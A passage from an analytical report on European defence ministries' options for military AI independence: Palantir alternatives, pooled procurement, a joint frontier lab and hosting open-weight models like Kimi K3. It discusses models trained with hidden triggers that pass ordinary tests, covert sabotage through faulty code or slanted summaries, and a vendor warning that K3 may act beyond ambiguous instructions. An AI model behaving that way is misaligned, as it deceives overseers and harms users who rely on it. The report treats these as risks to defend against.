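On 28 April 2026 Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, head of the German military's cyber command, confirmed that the armed forces would not use Palantir for their planned military cloud and AI project. Daum was interested in what the software could do, but said that giving industry staff access to the national database was "simply inconceivable at the moment" (quoted in Desmarais, *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements*).

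The objection is to suppliers' staff, and only indirectly to American software. Palantir typically sends its own engineers to work beside a customer and connect the data. Taken literally, Daum's rule would also keep out a German contractor's engineers. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project* (2026) interprets it as a ban on foreign suppliers' personnel, and notes that police in three German states can keep using Palantir. The refusal does not extend to every American company, since the armed forces are still due to receive Google's disconnected clouds.

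By September the armed forces were comparing offers from 30 companies and planned to introduce a system in 2027, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026). In mid-November Germany had shortlisted a handful of them, without Palantir, but had not announced a winner. One anonymous person familiar with the selection told Reuters that none of the candidates would match Palantir but that they should meet about 80% of the forces' needs within a year. The person did not explain how those needs were measured. The remaining 20% might be convenience features or the targeting functions that matter most in a war.

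ChapsVision is among the companies Germany has considered. Helsing, a German defence AI company, unveiled a rival called Clarity in November. Helsing says it could deliver an early version to the German brigade in Lithuania within months, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026). That brigade would probably be among the first German units to fight in a war with Russia, so it needs such software most urgently and can least tolerate an immature product. The German armed forces already use SitaWare.

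Helsing has given Germany's procurement office the source code of a mission operating system for the armed forces, according to hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026). With the code, the office can in principle hire another company to maintain or change the system, provided it can find engineers who understand it. India, by contrast, lacks the source code for its French-built Rafale fighters.

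Palantir still hopes to change German minds. It argues that its software has proved itself in combat, and denies that anyone could switch off NATO's version remotely from the United States. Richard Barrons, a retired general who led Britain's strategic command, told Bloomberg that it "would be crazy to exclude" Palantir, because Europe would be giving up world-leading capabilities. Even Mougeolle, a competitor, concedes that European military software is not yet world-class.

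### National models in other countries

The Sovereign AI Index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists government-backed projects since 2023 that aim to reduce a country's dependence on others for computing infrastructure, models or data. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) counted 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. The index measures the number of projects rather than their funding, so a regional language model counts as much as a national computing cluster. Forty percent of the countries have only one project, and some projects are not yet running.

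Infrastructure made up 80% of the government AI projects added in the first half of 2026. About 40% of the model projects train a model from scratch, a record share, because governments fear losing access to foreign suppliers. Most of the other model projects that disclose their starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model, and three-fifths of those models are American.

Nobody can recall weights that a government has already downloaded, so fear of a cut-off is a weaker reason to train a model from scratch than it first appears. Training from scratch mainly preserves the skills a country would need to build its next model if foreign companies stopped publishing theirs.

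CNAS judges that all the models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but clever training can hardly make up for a fortyfold difference. Small models can still do particular jobs well. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained from scratch in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translated them better than one of Meta's Llama models.

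India has 11 projects, more than any other country, and two of them have produced the models Sarvam and Param2. South Korea is one of the few countries with working programmes for computing, models and data together, and it is also developing a model for its shipbuilding industry. Korean yards build warships, so the navy might benefit indirectly, but a model for shipbuilders is very different from one for staff officers. CNAS names no military user for any of these models, though it mentions a French defence AI programme and a Ukrainian defence data platform.

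CNAS does not name a military user for a Japanese model either. Canada is better placed because it has Cohere, so its defence department could sign an agreement like France's with Mistral. Armed forces do not always publicise what they use, so some of these countries may have military users that CNAS does not mention. But on the public record it describes, national models are used mainly for language, industry and civilian administration.

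### Two products called "national AI"

When a government announces "national AI" for defence, it may mean either a model or the software that gathers data, shows it on a map and passes questions to a model. Middle powers have had very different results with the two.

No middle power has matched the frontier with a model of its own, but Mistral has given France a capable domestic model that runs on machines the ministry controls. Leicht estimated that a joint attempt to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion. Artemis, despite its delays, had cost a little over €120 million by 2024.

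Several states have shown that they can make the software. The French and German forces and parts of NATO use Denmark's SitaWare, Ukraine fights with Delta, and ChapsVision has won intelligence customers against larger companies. Matching the quality of Palantir's software is harder. European officials told Reuters that Europe has no company with Palantir's scale and operational experience, and NATO's top commander, an American general, has yet to find anything that combines such diverse data as flexibly. But the gap is in engineering and practice, which a ministry can buy over several years, whereas a state that wants a frontier model must also match the leaders' spending on chips every year.

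The software may also matter more than the model for independence, because its owner can replace the model without retraining officers. A French model inside Palantir's Maven would leave the data connections and the officers' habits tied to an American supplier.

The weakness of the national route is that each state tends to build its own platform. France has Arcadia, Germany is choosing something else, and the Netherlands expects to combine Dutch and other European products. Derk Boswijk, the Dutch minister responsible for arms procurement, told Reuters that Europe knows a great deal about AI and decision-making but that this knowledge is "very fragmented, and that is the problem".

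## The case for buying and building jointly

The fragmentation Boswijk complains of is expensive. According to *Rebuilding deterrence* (2026), a study from EUISS, the EU's security think tank, Europe spends around half as much on defence as the United States, but the money is split too many ways to produce comparable fighting power. Europe still depends heavily on the US for command systems and intelligence, the fields where armed forces most want AI.

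Supporters of pooled funding disagree about what it should fund. Some want a jointly funded company that trains a frontier model. That would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and no government has offered to pay. Others want pooled procurement, in which several states buy models, computing and military software under a shared contract. This would mostly redirect money that ministries would spend anyway, and existing agencies could run it.

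### A joint developer at the frontier

In November 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposed a multinational partnership, arguing that no mid-sized economy could close the gap with the US and China alone. In June 2026, Leicht estimated the four-year cost of such a project, but warned that the chip and data-centre figures could be far off and was confident only of the order of magnitude.

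| Item | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, needing 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political support at home | $80 billion | Energy subsidies, payments to regions that host data centres, dividends for people the project harms |
| Staff | $65 billion | About 3,150 people, mostly from the leading laboratories |
| Existing AI companies | $25 billion | Roughly half the coalition's sector, at close to current valuations |
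| Temporary computing | $25 billion | Rented chips and requisitioned public supercomputers |
| Power | $13 billion | $10 billion for grids and generation, $3 billion for running costs |
| Foreign coding agents | $3 billion | The first 18 months, until the project has its own |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. More than half goes on chips and the buildings that house them, at nearly $100,000 per chip. To estimate the number of chips, Leicht assumed that the project needs about as much computing as one big American laboratory has already scheduled. The project would serve far fewer customers than an American company but need more computing for experiments.

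The staff bill is so large because the project would have to pay in cash instead of offering shares that might soar in value. Seven founders would get hundreds of millions of dollars each. The 3,000 technical staff would cost about $40 billion, or over $3 million a year per person, and the project would spend at least another $10 billion compensating recruits for the shares they gave up. Leicht also allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers. Their stated salaries of $5–8 million a year come to less than half of that, but the discrepancy is small compared with the cost of the chips.

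Leicht would start the coalition with the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would get a standing invitation, but Leicht doubts that they would join reliably, because they depend on American security guarantees. Leicht included all three when claiming that the coalition could easily afford the project, so that claim is weaker without them. The core members would then have to provide about $125 billion a year. That is still less than 1% of the EU's annual output, and Leicht compares the total to special debt packages that Germany has taken on alone.

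The developer would be organised like a private laboratory, with a few founders running the research. Each government would appoint a "project czar" of ministerial or similar rank, who would handle relations with the company but stay out of technical decisions. The states would own most of the company at first and could sell part of it later, as with Airbus. A state that left early would lose its stake, which is Leicht's main protection against Washington tempting members away. Other middle powers could pay for guaranteed access without getting a full vote. The project would absorb people and technology from Mistral and Cohere but would not build on either company, because Leicht thinks top researchers regard them as failures.

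Leicht considers the project feasible mainly because it needs no scientific breakthrough. American laboratories have already shown that the method works, and departing researchers take much of the knowledge with them. Australia, Scandinavia, France and others have power for data centres, and Germany built gas terminals within ten months after Russian supplies collapsed in 2022. Leicht expects a model a few months behind the frontier soon after the first data centres open, and a frontier model about two years after the project's launch.

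Delay is expensive. A financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the time a data centre waits for power affects its returns more than energy prices or taxes do. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American centre more than $500 million over its life. In the interview with Reed (2026) for 80,000 Hours, Leicht expected every six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the cost of the whole project. At that rate, a coalition formed at the end of 2026 would already face a bill of about $600 billion.

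### The chips have to come from America

The project's most serious weakness is its reliance on chips from Nvidia, an American company. The US government could refuse to license them, and it would have a motive, since the project would aim to build abroad the kind of model Washington had just restricted at home. It could also block access to the coding agents that now do much of the work in AI laboratories. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

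Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales to the coalition, its members would withhold goods that American chip supply depends on, such as the lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the sales. The threat would be stronger if it included memory chips, but those come mainly from South Korea, which Leicht does not expect to join. A core coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia would therefore depend largely on ASML for its leverage.

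The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, doubts that ASML gives Europe much leverage. In past negotiations over export controls, ASML's monopoly brought more American pressure on Europe and almost no concessions, because Washington could retaliate in trade, finance and security. guywj proposes that the same coalition first pool all its supply-chain strengths to bargain for access to American models, and build its own only if that fails. Bargaining first would test, at little expense, whether the members can hold together under pressure, as they would also have to do in Leicht's project.

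A smaller project is the obvious compromise. CFG, a Brussels think tank, would like the EU's Frontier AI Initiative to include Canadian, Swiss and British partners. Leicht thinks the EU has already weakened the initiative, and rejects the compromise on principle, arguing that a company some months behind doesn't solve the problem if Washington cuts off access to frontier models, and that importing is cheaper if Washington keeps selling them. This test is too strict for a defence ministry. Leicht concedes that such a company gives its home state secure models that it can retrain on secret data, and much staff work needs nothing better. But that is a reason to support a company like Mistral, which costs far less than $500 billion.

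### How pooled procurement works

In pooled procurement, the ministries first agree on what the product has to do, such as searching classified documents in eight languages on a disconnected machine, and give up national extras that would turn one product into several. One state or agency then negotiates and signs for everyone, as NATO's communications agency did with Maven. Each member commits to a volume, such as a number of users or hours of computing over five years, and the supplier can borrow against those commitments to expand.

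The members can also share testing. Each new version of a model needs checking on military tasks, and one team can do this for ten countries almost as cheaply as for one. This works only if the countries agree on what counts as a pass. GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, warns that NATO and the EU are developing separate testing frameworks and data architectures for military AI that may diverge.

A group of buyers can ask for clauses that a single ministry would struggle to get, such as the right to keep running the last delivered model after a contract ends. But an American export order would override a joint contract as easily as a national one, so the group would still need its own model weights and chips.

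Joint production can begin with just two countries. In May 2026 Germany and Ukraine launched "Brave Germany", a programme that includes about 5,000 jointly produced AI-enabled strike drones (Desmarais, 2026, *Europe's AI defence revolution*).

### The money and the agencies that exist

**The European Defence Fund** pays for research and development, not for equipment in service. A consortium normally needs at least three organisations from three different EU states or Norway, and companies under outside control can take part only with security guarantees. In April 2026 the Commission announced €1.07 billion for 57 projects, chosen from 410 proposals (European Commission, 2025). *EU spends EUR 1.07 bn on 57 defence projects* (EUbusiness, 2026) gives €675 million for development and €332 million for research, which add up to just over €1 billion, less than the announced total.

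No published total shows how much of this goes to AI. Fiott (2026), a policy brief from a Brussels university centre, breaks the awards down by field. The fields closest to AI are cyber (€54 million), information superiority (€39 million) and digital transformation (€27 million). Together they received about 11% of the money, while ground combat received €191 million. Some of that 11% has little to do with AI, and some AI work is funded through drone and sensor projects in other fields.

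Spending on language models is easier to identify. Welcomeurope's *European Defence Fund* lists a €27 million call for systems that let soldiers converse with an AI, with fewer invented answers as one of the aims. Leicht's developer would spend that amount in a little over two hours. VTT's *Finnish companies strengthening Europe’s defence* describes one of the projects, DIALOG AI, which develops and tests language technology for defence.

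The fund is also slow for this purpose. The Commission began signing grants from its 2024 call only in December 2025, according to the law firm CMS, while AI companies release new models every few months. The 2026 call, worth about €1 billion, concentrates on interceptors, a battle tank, a rocket launcher and a semi-autonomous vessel.

**SAFE** is much larger. It offers EU states €150 billion in loans for arms purchases, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *The EU's Burgeoning Defence Role* (2026), which summarises a paper from IISS, a London defence institute. States are normally supposed to buy jointly, and at least 65% of the components by cost must come from the EU, Ukraine, Norway or a few other European partners. For a group of products that includes AI, the supplier must also be free to change the design without permission from a country outside the scheme, which would probably rule out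 Maven or Gemini.

In December 2025, Canada became the first country outside Europe to reach an agreement to take part in SAFE, shortly after Britain's talks broke down over the entry fee. Canada can't borrow, but its companies can compete on better terms, so Cohere could in principle supply a model under a SAFE contract. Nobody appears to have published AI's share of the loans.

The EU also has a €1.5 billion defence industry programme for 2026 and 2027. The Italian institute IAI (2026) sees the programme's main value in "projects of common interest", a label for long-term projects that several states share. IAI would reserve the label for a few flagship projects, above all air and missile defence.

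The European Defence Agency has no large procurement budget. Groups of EU states pay for its projects case by case, and since 2023 it has arranged joint contracts for artillery ammunition on their behalf. It could arrange similar contracts for AI software if enough ministries asked.

**NATO's common funding** was about €4.6 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.3% of what the allies spend on defence. It pays for NATO's headquarters and shared infrastructure, so it can buy Maven for a NATO command but not for the Polish army. Because Maven's price is secret, AI's share of common funding is unknown. Twenty-four allied governments also run the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in defence start-ups, according to GMF's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration*. NATO decides by consensus, so the United States could block any common purchase meant to reduce the allies' dependence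 on it.

The EU can act without Washington but leaves out Britain. Fix and Fiott (2026), in *Europe's Defense Dilemma*, consider a third framework, a coalition of willing European states that includes Ukraine. It would be the most flexible of the three but would have no central planning staff of its own, so they propose that it rely on permanent NATO or EU structures. For AI, that could mean a few ministries agreeing on a requirement and hiring an existing agency to buy for them.

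### The quarrel over Arcadia

France and Germany tried something like this in July 2026, when their leaders, Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz, decided to study a shared digital system for Europe's armed forces. It would give commanders a single picture built from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. The leaders' declaration named Arcadia, the French army's counterpart to Maven, "as well as comparable German solutions".

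German officials were much less keen in private. TNW's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* summarises internal notes that Politico obtained. The officials feared that Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on French ones, and wanted nothing to undermine Germany's own platform. They complained that Arcadia's data and technology came exclusively from French defence companies, listing Mistral, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. Airbus is an odd entry, since the German state owns as much of it as the French state does. But Arcadia could not run without the other three, and a French government could in theory pressure them as Washington pressured Anthropic.

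France also lost the €3.3 million in EU money earmarked for Arcadia when the Commission concluded that it did not qualify as a defence project of common interest. France protested without success, though it may apply again when the project is more mature. The label mattered more than the money, which France can easily afford, because it would have helped France present Arcadia to its neighbours as a European system.

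Arcadia was not pooled procurement, because France wrote the requirement and chose the suppliers before looking for partners. Germany would have joined a project in which it had made none of the decisions. If the two countries had agreed on a common requirement and opened the tender to companies from both, they might have ended up with the same software, but German officials would have had far less to object to. According to the German notes, whatever Germany builds must exchange information with the French system. The two countries therefore need at least to agree on data formats, and they may share nothing more, because Germany is now choosing its own platform from a shortlist.

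A joint frontier developer would face the same suspicion with far more money at stake. Leicht would try to prevent this by choosing founders from several countries, spreading the offices across several cities and not building on any national champion. Giving every member its own copy of the weights would also help. But the governments would still have to agree on where to put data centres worth almost $300 billion.

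### A tanker fleet and a fighter jet

Europe's shared fleet of tanker aircraft shows how joint buying can work. In 2016 the Netherlands and Luxembourg ordered two Airbus A330 tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight. The fleet grew as Germany, Norway, Belgium and Czechia joined by buying shares of the flying hours. OCCAR, a European organisation that manages joint arms programmes, handled the purchase. NATO owns the aircraft, its support agency manages them, and crews from several countries fly them from a main base in Eindhoven.

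France, Germany and Spain wanted to jointly develop a new fighter, drones and a data network through the Future Combat Air System. The fighter part collapsed in 2026 after years of disputes between Dassault, the French manufacturer, and Airbus's defence division.

The tanker already existed, so the members had no design work to fight over. Each country paid for the hours it wanted, and a small country could join without renegotiating the whole agreement. The fighter had not been built, and two companies that each expected a leading role had to divide the work while their governments defended them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) draws a similar lesson from civil aviation. Airbus had its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivery and customers with binding orders, all of which Gaia-X, the European cloud project, lacked.

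Models, chips and cloud services resemble the tankers because they are already on sale and members can split the cost by usage. Command software is a mixed case, because several armies already use Denmark's SitaWare, whereas Arcadia is still in development. A frontier developer would be much more like the fighter, though Leicht's plan would at least make one company responsible for the result. Unlike a tanker, which is useful for decades, a model can be out of date within a year, so a joint contract would have to cover a stream of new versions, and the members would have to keep agreeing on which to adopt.

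### What ICDS and Brookings recommend

ICDS (2026), the Tallinn institute, urged European allies in November to deploy military AI faster, coherently and safely, and to step up national and collective efforts to build "an entire European AI ecosystem". ICDS's October brief, *The Neo-Prime Time* (2026), recommends that Europe help its own "neo-primes" grow quickly. These are young firms like Palantir and Anduril that sell military AI and increasingly integrate whole weapon systems. The brief argues that, because these firms depend on other companies' models and chips, autonomy requires either control of every layer or uninterrupted access to it. Control of the model layer at the frontier would cost something like Leicht's $500 billion, whereas good contracts and a reliable fallback could be enough for uninterrupted access.

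Brookings, a Washington think tank, wants middle powers to use their purchasing power. EU public authorities spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services, compared with a planned €10 billion in public money for the EU's largest AI data centres. Brookings proposes that European states, Japan and South Korea commit a fixed share of their purchases in certain categories, including defence, for a set number of years. The commitment would be binding, so that companies could raise money on it, and reciprocal, so that Korean and Japanese suppliers could bid in Europe and European suppliers in Asia. World Trade Organization rules limit this kind of preference, so Brookings would rely on their security exceptions.

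Members would get access to shared computing, models and intellectual property in proportion to their contributions, and would lose it if they stopped contributing. Large allocations would need a supermajority, so no single state could dominate or block decisions. Brookings proposes beginning with a small group around Noetra, a Japanese venture that develops models for robots and has 44 investors. Starting there would help a defence ministry with maintenance and manufacturing well before it helped with work at headquarters. Noetra plans to train on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still depend on American exports.

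Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, argues that governments cannot create a European competitor by buying its products. If three large European governments together paid Mistral $3 billion a year, that would equal only 6% of Anthropic's revenue. Their staff would also be using a worse product, since Grimm finds that Mistral's Medium 3.5 performs worse than one of OpenAI's smallest models and costs fourteen times as much. Like Leicht, Grimm expects weaker AI to leave government networks easier to attack.

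The objection would be strong if Brookings proposed requiring everyone to buy a European general-purpose model, but it would apply the preference only where security and legal control matter more than price. In those cases, it expects the value to come more from operational data and reliable integration than from the model. Brookings would rather a coalition adapt an American or Chinese open-weight model than pay to build a duplicate, where it can do so securely and cheaply.

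## The case for running open models at home and concentrating on use

Brookings suggests that a coalition adapt an existing open-weight model. This points to a cheaper strategy, in which a state controls how models are run and leaves their training to others. Supporters usually add that armed forces fall behind mainly because they don't use tools they already have access to. The two ideas are separate, since a ministry could adopt a rented American model just as quickly, but both imply spending on computers, engineers and users instead of training runs.

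### Use before invention

Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern argue for concentrating on use in *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary published in February 2026 by RUSI, a London defence institute. They accept that a few military tasks may need a model that is milliseconds faster than the enemy's. But they think a model "near the front of the pack" is good enough for most work once an organisation has built it into its routines. They also think Britain and Canada have often failed to turn strong research into working systems.

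They propose a British-Canadian partnership to fix this. A jointly funded accelerator would fund defence systems that are ready to deploy, including hardware-heavy projects that private investors avoid, but not open-ended studies. The two countries would buy to common standards, and Canada would draw on the testing experience of Britain's AI Security Institute. Their armed forces would test systems in shared wargames covering intelligence, logistics, cyber operations and command, and use the results in purchasing decisions. A visa and exchange scheme would let specialists move between the two countries, and allies in Europe and Asia could join the partnership later.

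The proposal has no budget, and the commentary gives no example of a force that fell behind because it was slow to adopt AI. It also does not specify who would control the models. It counts Google DeepMind as a British strength, although Google would have to obey an American export order.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, pays more attention to control in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026). It argues that states that fail to use available AI will fall behind, whether or not they have frontier models. It recommends some domestic computing for national security and health care, but thinks governments often exaggerate how much they need. Its first recommendation is still to secure access to frontier models, so it would not want a ministry to rely on open models alone.

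A second paper, the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), argues against building national models from scratch, predicting that they would fall behind within months and still depend on foreign chips. It favours open weights because defence and intelligence agencies can inspect them, retrain them and run them on their own secure machines. It also describes Redbox, a tool that a British government team built for analysing complex documents. The team found that most users only wanted basic, secure access to a language model, and later retired the tool. Military staff use models for similar office work, so a ministry could learn a lot by putting an ordinary model into wide use before it pays for anything specialised.

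### Inference sovereignty

Woodward and Rogoyski call control over running models "inference sovereignty". It is the most expensive of the four forms of control they consider attainable for states without frontier developers.

| Form | What the state does | Rough cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference sovereignty | Runs open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure on machines it controls | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government or company withdraws a model |
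| Data and governance sovereignty | Controls its training and operational data and has the legal power to audit systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreigners see sensitive data |
| National models | Adapts open-weight models to its languages and priority fields | Under $10 million per model | The market neglects local needs |
| Evaluation and talent | Tests models independently and trains people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The state cannot judge or absorb the technology |

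The costs are the two researchers' own estimates and indicate only orders of magnitude. Even so, the testers and engineers could cost more than the machines within a few years, and a ministry that budgets only for hardware will have a data centre it cannot use well.

Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing national capability "a floor, not parity". They recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keep an open-weight fallback at home. In practice, choosing suppliers from different countries would mean one American and one Chinese. A power company might accept that, but a NATO defence ministry almost certainly would not, so the open-weight fallback matters more to a ministry than to most other users. A June 2026 presidential memorandum similarly tells American national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source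 models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control.

### How a ministry installs an open model

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a useful example because it is one of the largest open models. Moonshot published the model's weights in July 2026.

The ministry first downloads the weights. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* lists 96 files totalling about 1.56 terabytes, and the company had the model running on release day without any deal with Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the weights locally, because a government can close a download site as easily as an online service. The ministry should also keep the licence. According to Thunder Compute, a cloud company, K3's licence permits internal use and further training, and requires a separate agreement only from companies that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in annual revenue.

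Engineers next check the model's origin and integrity. They compute a digital fingerprint of each file and compare it with the one the developer published. A match proves that nobody altered the file on the way, but not that the developer trained the model honestly. Origin is harder to establish when a contractor supplies a model under its own name, because that model may be based on another. The ministry therefore needs a written record of every model in the chain.

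Security staff would have to check the accompanying software separately before it entered a classified network. The weight files hold only numbers, but the K3 launch instructions for vLLM, a free program for running large models, turn on a setting that lets the computer run code supplied with the model (vLLM, *Kimi K3 Is Here*, 2026). The first vLLM version for K3 worked only as a ready-made package that included several pre-release components.

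Engineers then carry the approved files into the classified network through a one-way transfer and install them on machines with no outside connection. They link the model to the ministry's document stores and restrict each officer's searches to files that the officer may read. Engineers must bring in every later software fix the same way.

Adapting the model can be as simple as letting it search national documents while it answers. Further training changes the weights so that the model learns the force's vocabulary and formats. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced free tools for running and further training K3 on the day the weights came out. If the ministry trains on secret documents, it has to classify the new weights too, because the model may repeat the documents' contents.

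Published scores are a poor guide to how the model will do on the ministry's own tasks. NVIDIA's model card (2026) calls for further testing on data from the intended use. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, which could be dangerous in a system that drafts orders. Moonshot recommends stating limits explicitly in the instructions, but a ministry would do better to enforce them as well, by giving the model access only to the files and tools each job needs. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend regularly moving security-critical work from the online frontier model to the domestic one, to check that the fallback works.

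Finally, the ministry replaces the model when a better one appears. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3 but scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a test made from Japanese financial certification exams. A ministry with enough machines for K3 could run the new version on them. It would have to repeat its security checks, further training and tests, and should keep the old model running until the new one passes.

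### What Kimi K3 would need

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that run it. K3 stores most of its 2.8 trillion parameters in four bits (half a byte) each, so they need about 1.4 terabytes. The published files are larger because they keep some numbers at higher precision. Storing everything in sixteen bits would take 5.6 terabytes. K3 uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token, but it uses different ones for different tokens, so all 2.8 trillion have to stay in memory.

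Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes each, provide about 2.3 terabytes of memory, according to a user's notes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That leaves roughly 700 gigabytes for the text the model is working on once the model is loaded. Eight chips of the previous generation, the B200, don't have enough memory, and vLLM puts the minimum at 16. The configuration in NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* uses 32 of the still older H200. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips to serve many users efficiently, though the model can run on fewer.

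SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives rental prices of $2.26 to $3.00 per chip per hour, or $160,000 to $210,000 a year for eight chips. A ministry can't put secret documents on rented commercial machines, so it would have to buy its own. Leicht assumed a price of nearly $100,000 per chip, including buildings, for a joint frontier project. At that price, eight chips would cost about $800,000 and 64 about $6 million. These figures exclude staff, and a second site in case of attack would double them.

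The number of people this would serve is harder to estimate. Lambda, a cloud company, ran 32 requests at once on 16 B200 chips, each request with about 6,000 words of input and 1,500 of output. Each took nearly four minutes, so the chips could finish about 520 an hour. At that rate, about $1.6 million of equipment could serve roughly 500 officers who each make one long request an hour. The answers would be shorter than 1,500 words, because K3 always reasons before it answers and the reasoning counts as output.

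At that rate, a force with 100,000 such users would need about 3,000 chips, or $300 million of equipment. This is probably a high estimate, because a large, well-run installation would clearly do better than Lambda's. SemiAnalysis measured about 6,000 tokens per second on each B300 chip, compared with 93 in Lambda's test, although the two figures aren't directly comparable. SemiAnalysis simulated coding sessions, where much of the input repeats and the machines can reuse earlier work. A ministry could also give routine work to a smaller model and keep K3 for difficult questions. The estimate of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for inference sovereignty therefore looks reasonable, even for a very large open model.

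Switching from Nvidia's chips to AMD's, which vLLM also supports, would not make the ministry less dependent on American suppliers.

### The best open weights are Chinese

The biggest difficulty with this strategy is that the strongest models a ministry can download come from China. The Tony Blair Institute put the Chinese share of new open-model adoption at 50 to 60% in early 2026, and the American share at 25 to 30%. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wanted.

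The two committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently from others in ways that ordinary tests miss. A developer could, for instance, train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase or date appears. Testers who didn't know the trigger would be unlikely to find it, and nobody can read through a model's trillions of weights as they would a program. The warning does not establish that anyone has planted such a trigger.

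Supporters of open models reply that a disconnected machine cannot send secrets to Beijing. Woodward and Rogoyski add that any organisation can contain a model by limiting its permissions and monitoring what it does, without owning a frontier model. These measures protect better against spying than against sabotage. A model could write slightly faulty code, or leave awkward facts out of a summary about Taiwan, without any network connection. A ministry could check important answers against a model from another country, or use Chinese models only for unclassified work. A closed American model could hide the same kinds of behaviour, and a ministry has fewer ways to look for them without access to the weights.

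American law may create a further problem. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no general American ban as of mid-October but described two proposals in Congress. One House bill would stop federal agencies buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models by Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others, including any model substantially derived from theirs. Neither would bind an allied ministry, but if an ally built its planning software on a retrained K3, American officers probably couldn't use the software in a joint headquarters.

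Washington could also press allies to stop using Chinese models altogether. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, described a reported plan for restrictions within the United States after K3's release and noted that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. According to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, an American panel approved adding DeepSeek and the other firms to the Entity List in June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing restricts what American firms may supply to a company, but would not in itself stop an ally from downloading its models. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is already on the list and still publishes its weights.

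Chips give Washington more leverage. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States, and Washington could ask others for similar promises. An American inspector would struggle to find K3 on an ally's secret network, but few ministries would risk deceiving their main intelligence partner. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that one government could end up controlling both the closed models and the fallback. They advise getting the weights lawfully and keeping them, along with the machines to run them.

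Beijing might stop the releases itself. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that the Chinese government has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, and notes that some new licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms. Chinese developers are also losing a lot of money and may eventually charge for models they now give away. A ministry would then get no successors to its models, and its fallback would lag further behind what its enemies use each year.

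A ministry that avoids Chinese weights has to accept a weaker model, though its choices are improving. The American start-up Reflection AI released Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, in October 2026. It would need about 250 gigabytes at four bits, a sixth of K3's requirement, so it would be much cheaper to run. Europe's main option is Mistral. A DeepSeek model with about half as many parameters outscored Mistral Large 4 on *JFinBench*, though a Japanese finance exam is a poor guide to how well a model would do staff work in French. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters, trained from scratch as part of a national programme.

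With these models, it is easier to argue for concentrating on use than for matching the frontier. Most of a ministry's investment is in chips, secure networks, document access and trained staff, and it can keep these when it changes models. A force could start with Beam or a Mistral model and later move to a better one from an acceptable country.

Ukraine has made a similar choice, adapting Google's open-weight Gemma into a national language model instead of training one from scratch. The country's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, wrote in a foreword for the Tony Blair Institute that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer".

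## Can Washington cut an ally off, and what keeps working if it does

A ministry that runs a weaker model on its own machines has a fallback if it loses access to a better one. The value of that fallback depends on how likely the loss is and how long it would last. The best evidence comes from June 2026, when the US government cut off every foreign user's access to two frontier models by sending a letter to one company.

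### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to the vetted cyber defenders in Project Glasswing.

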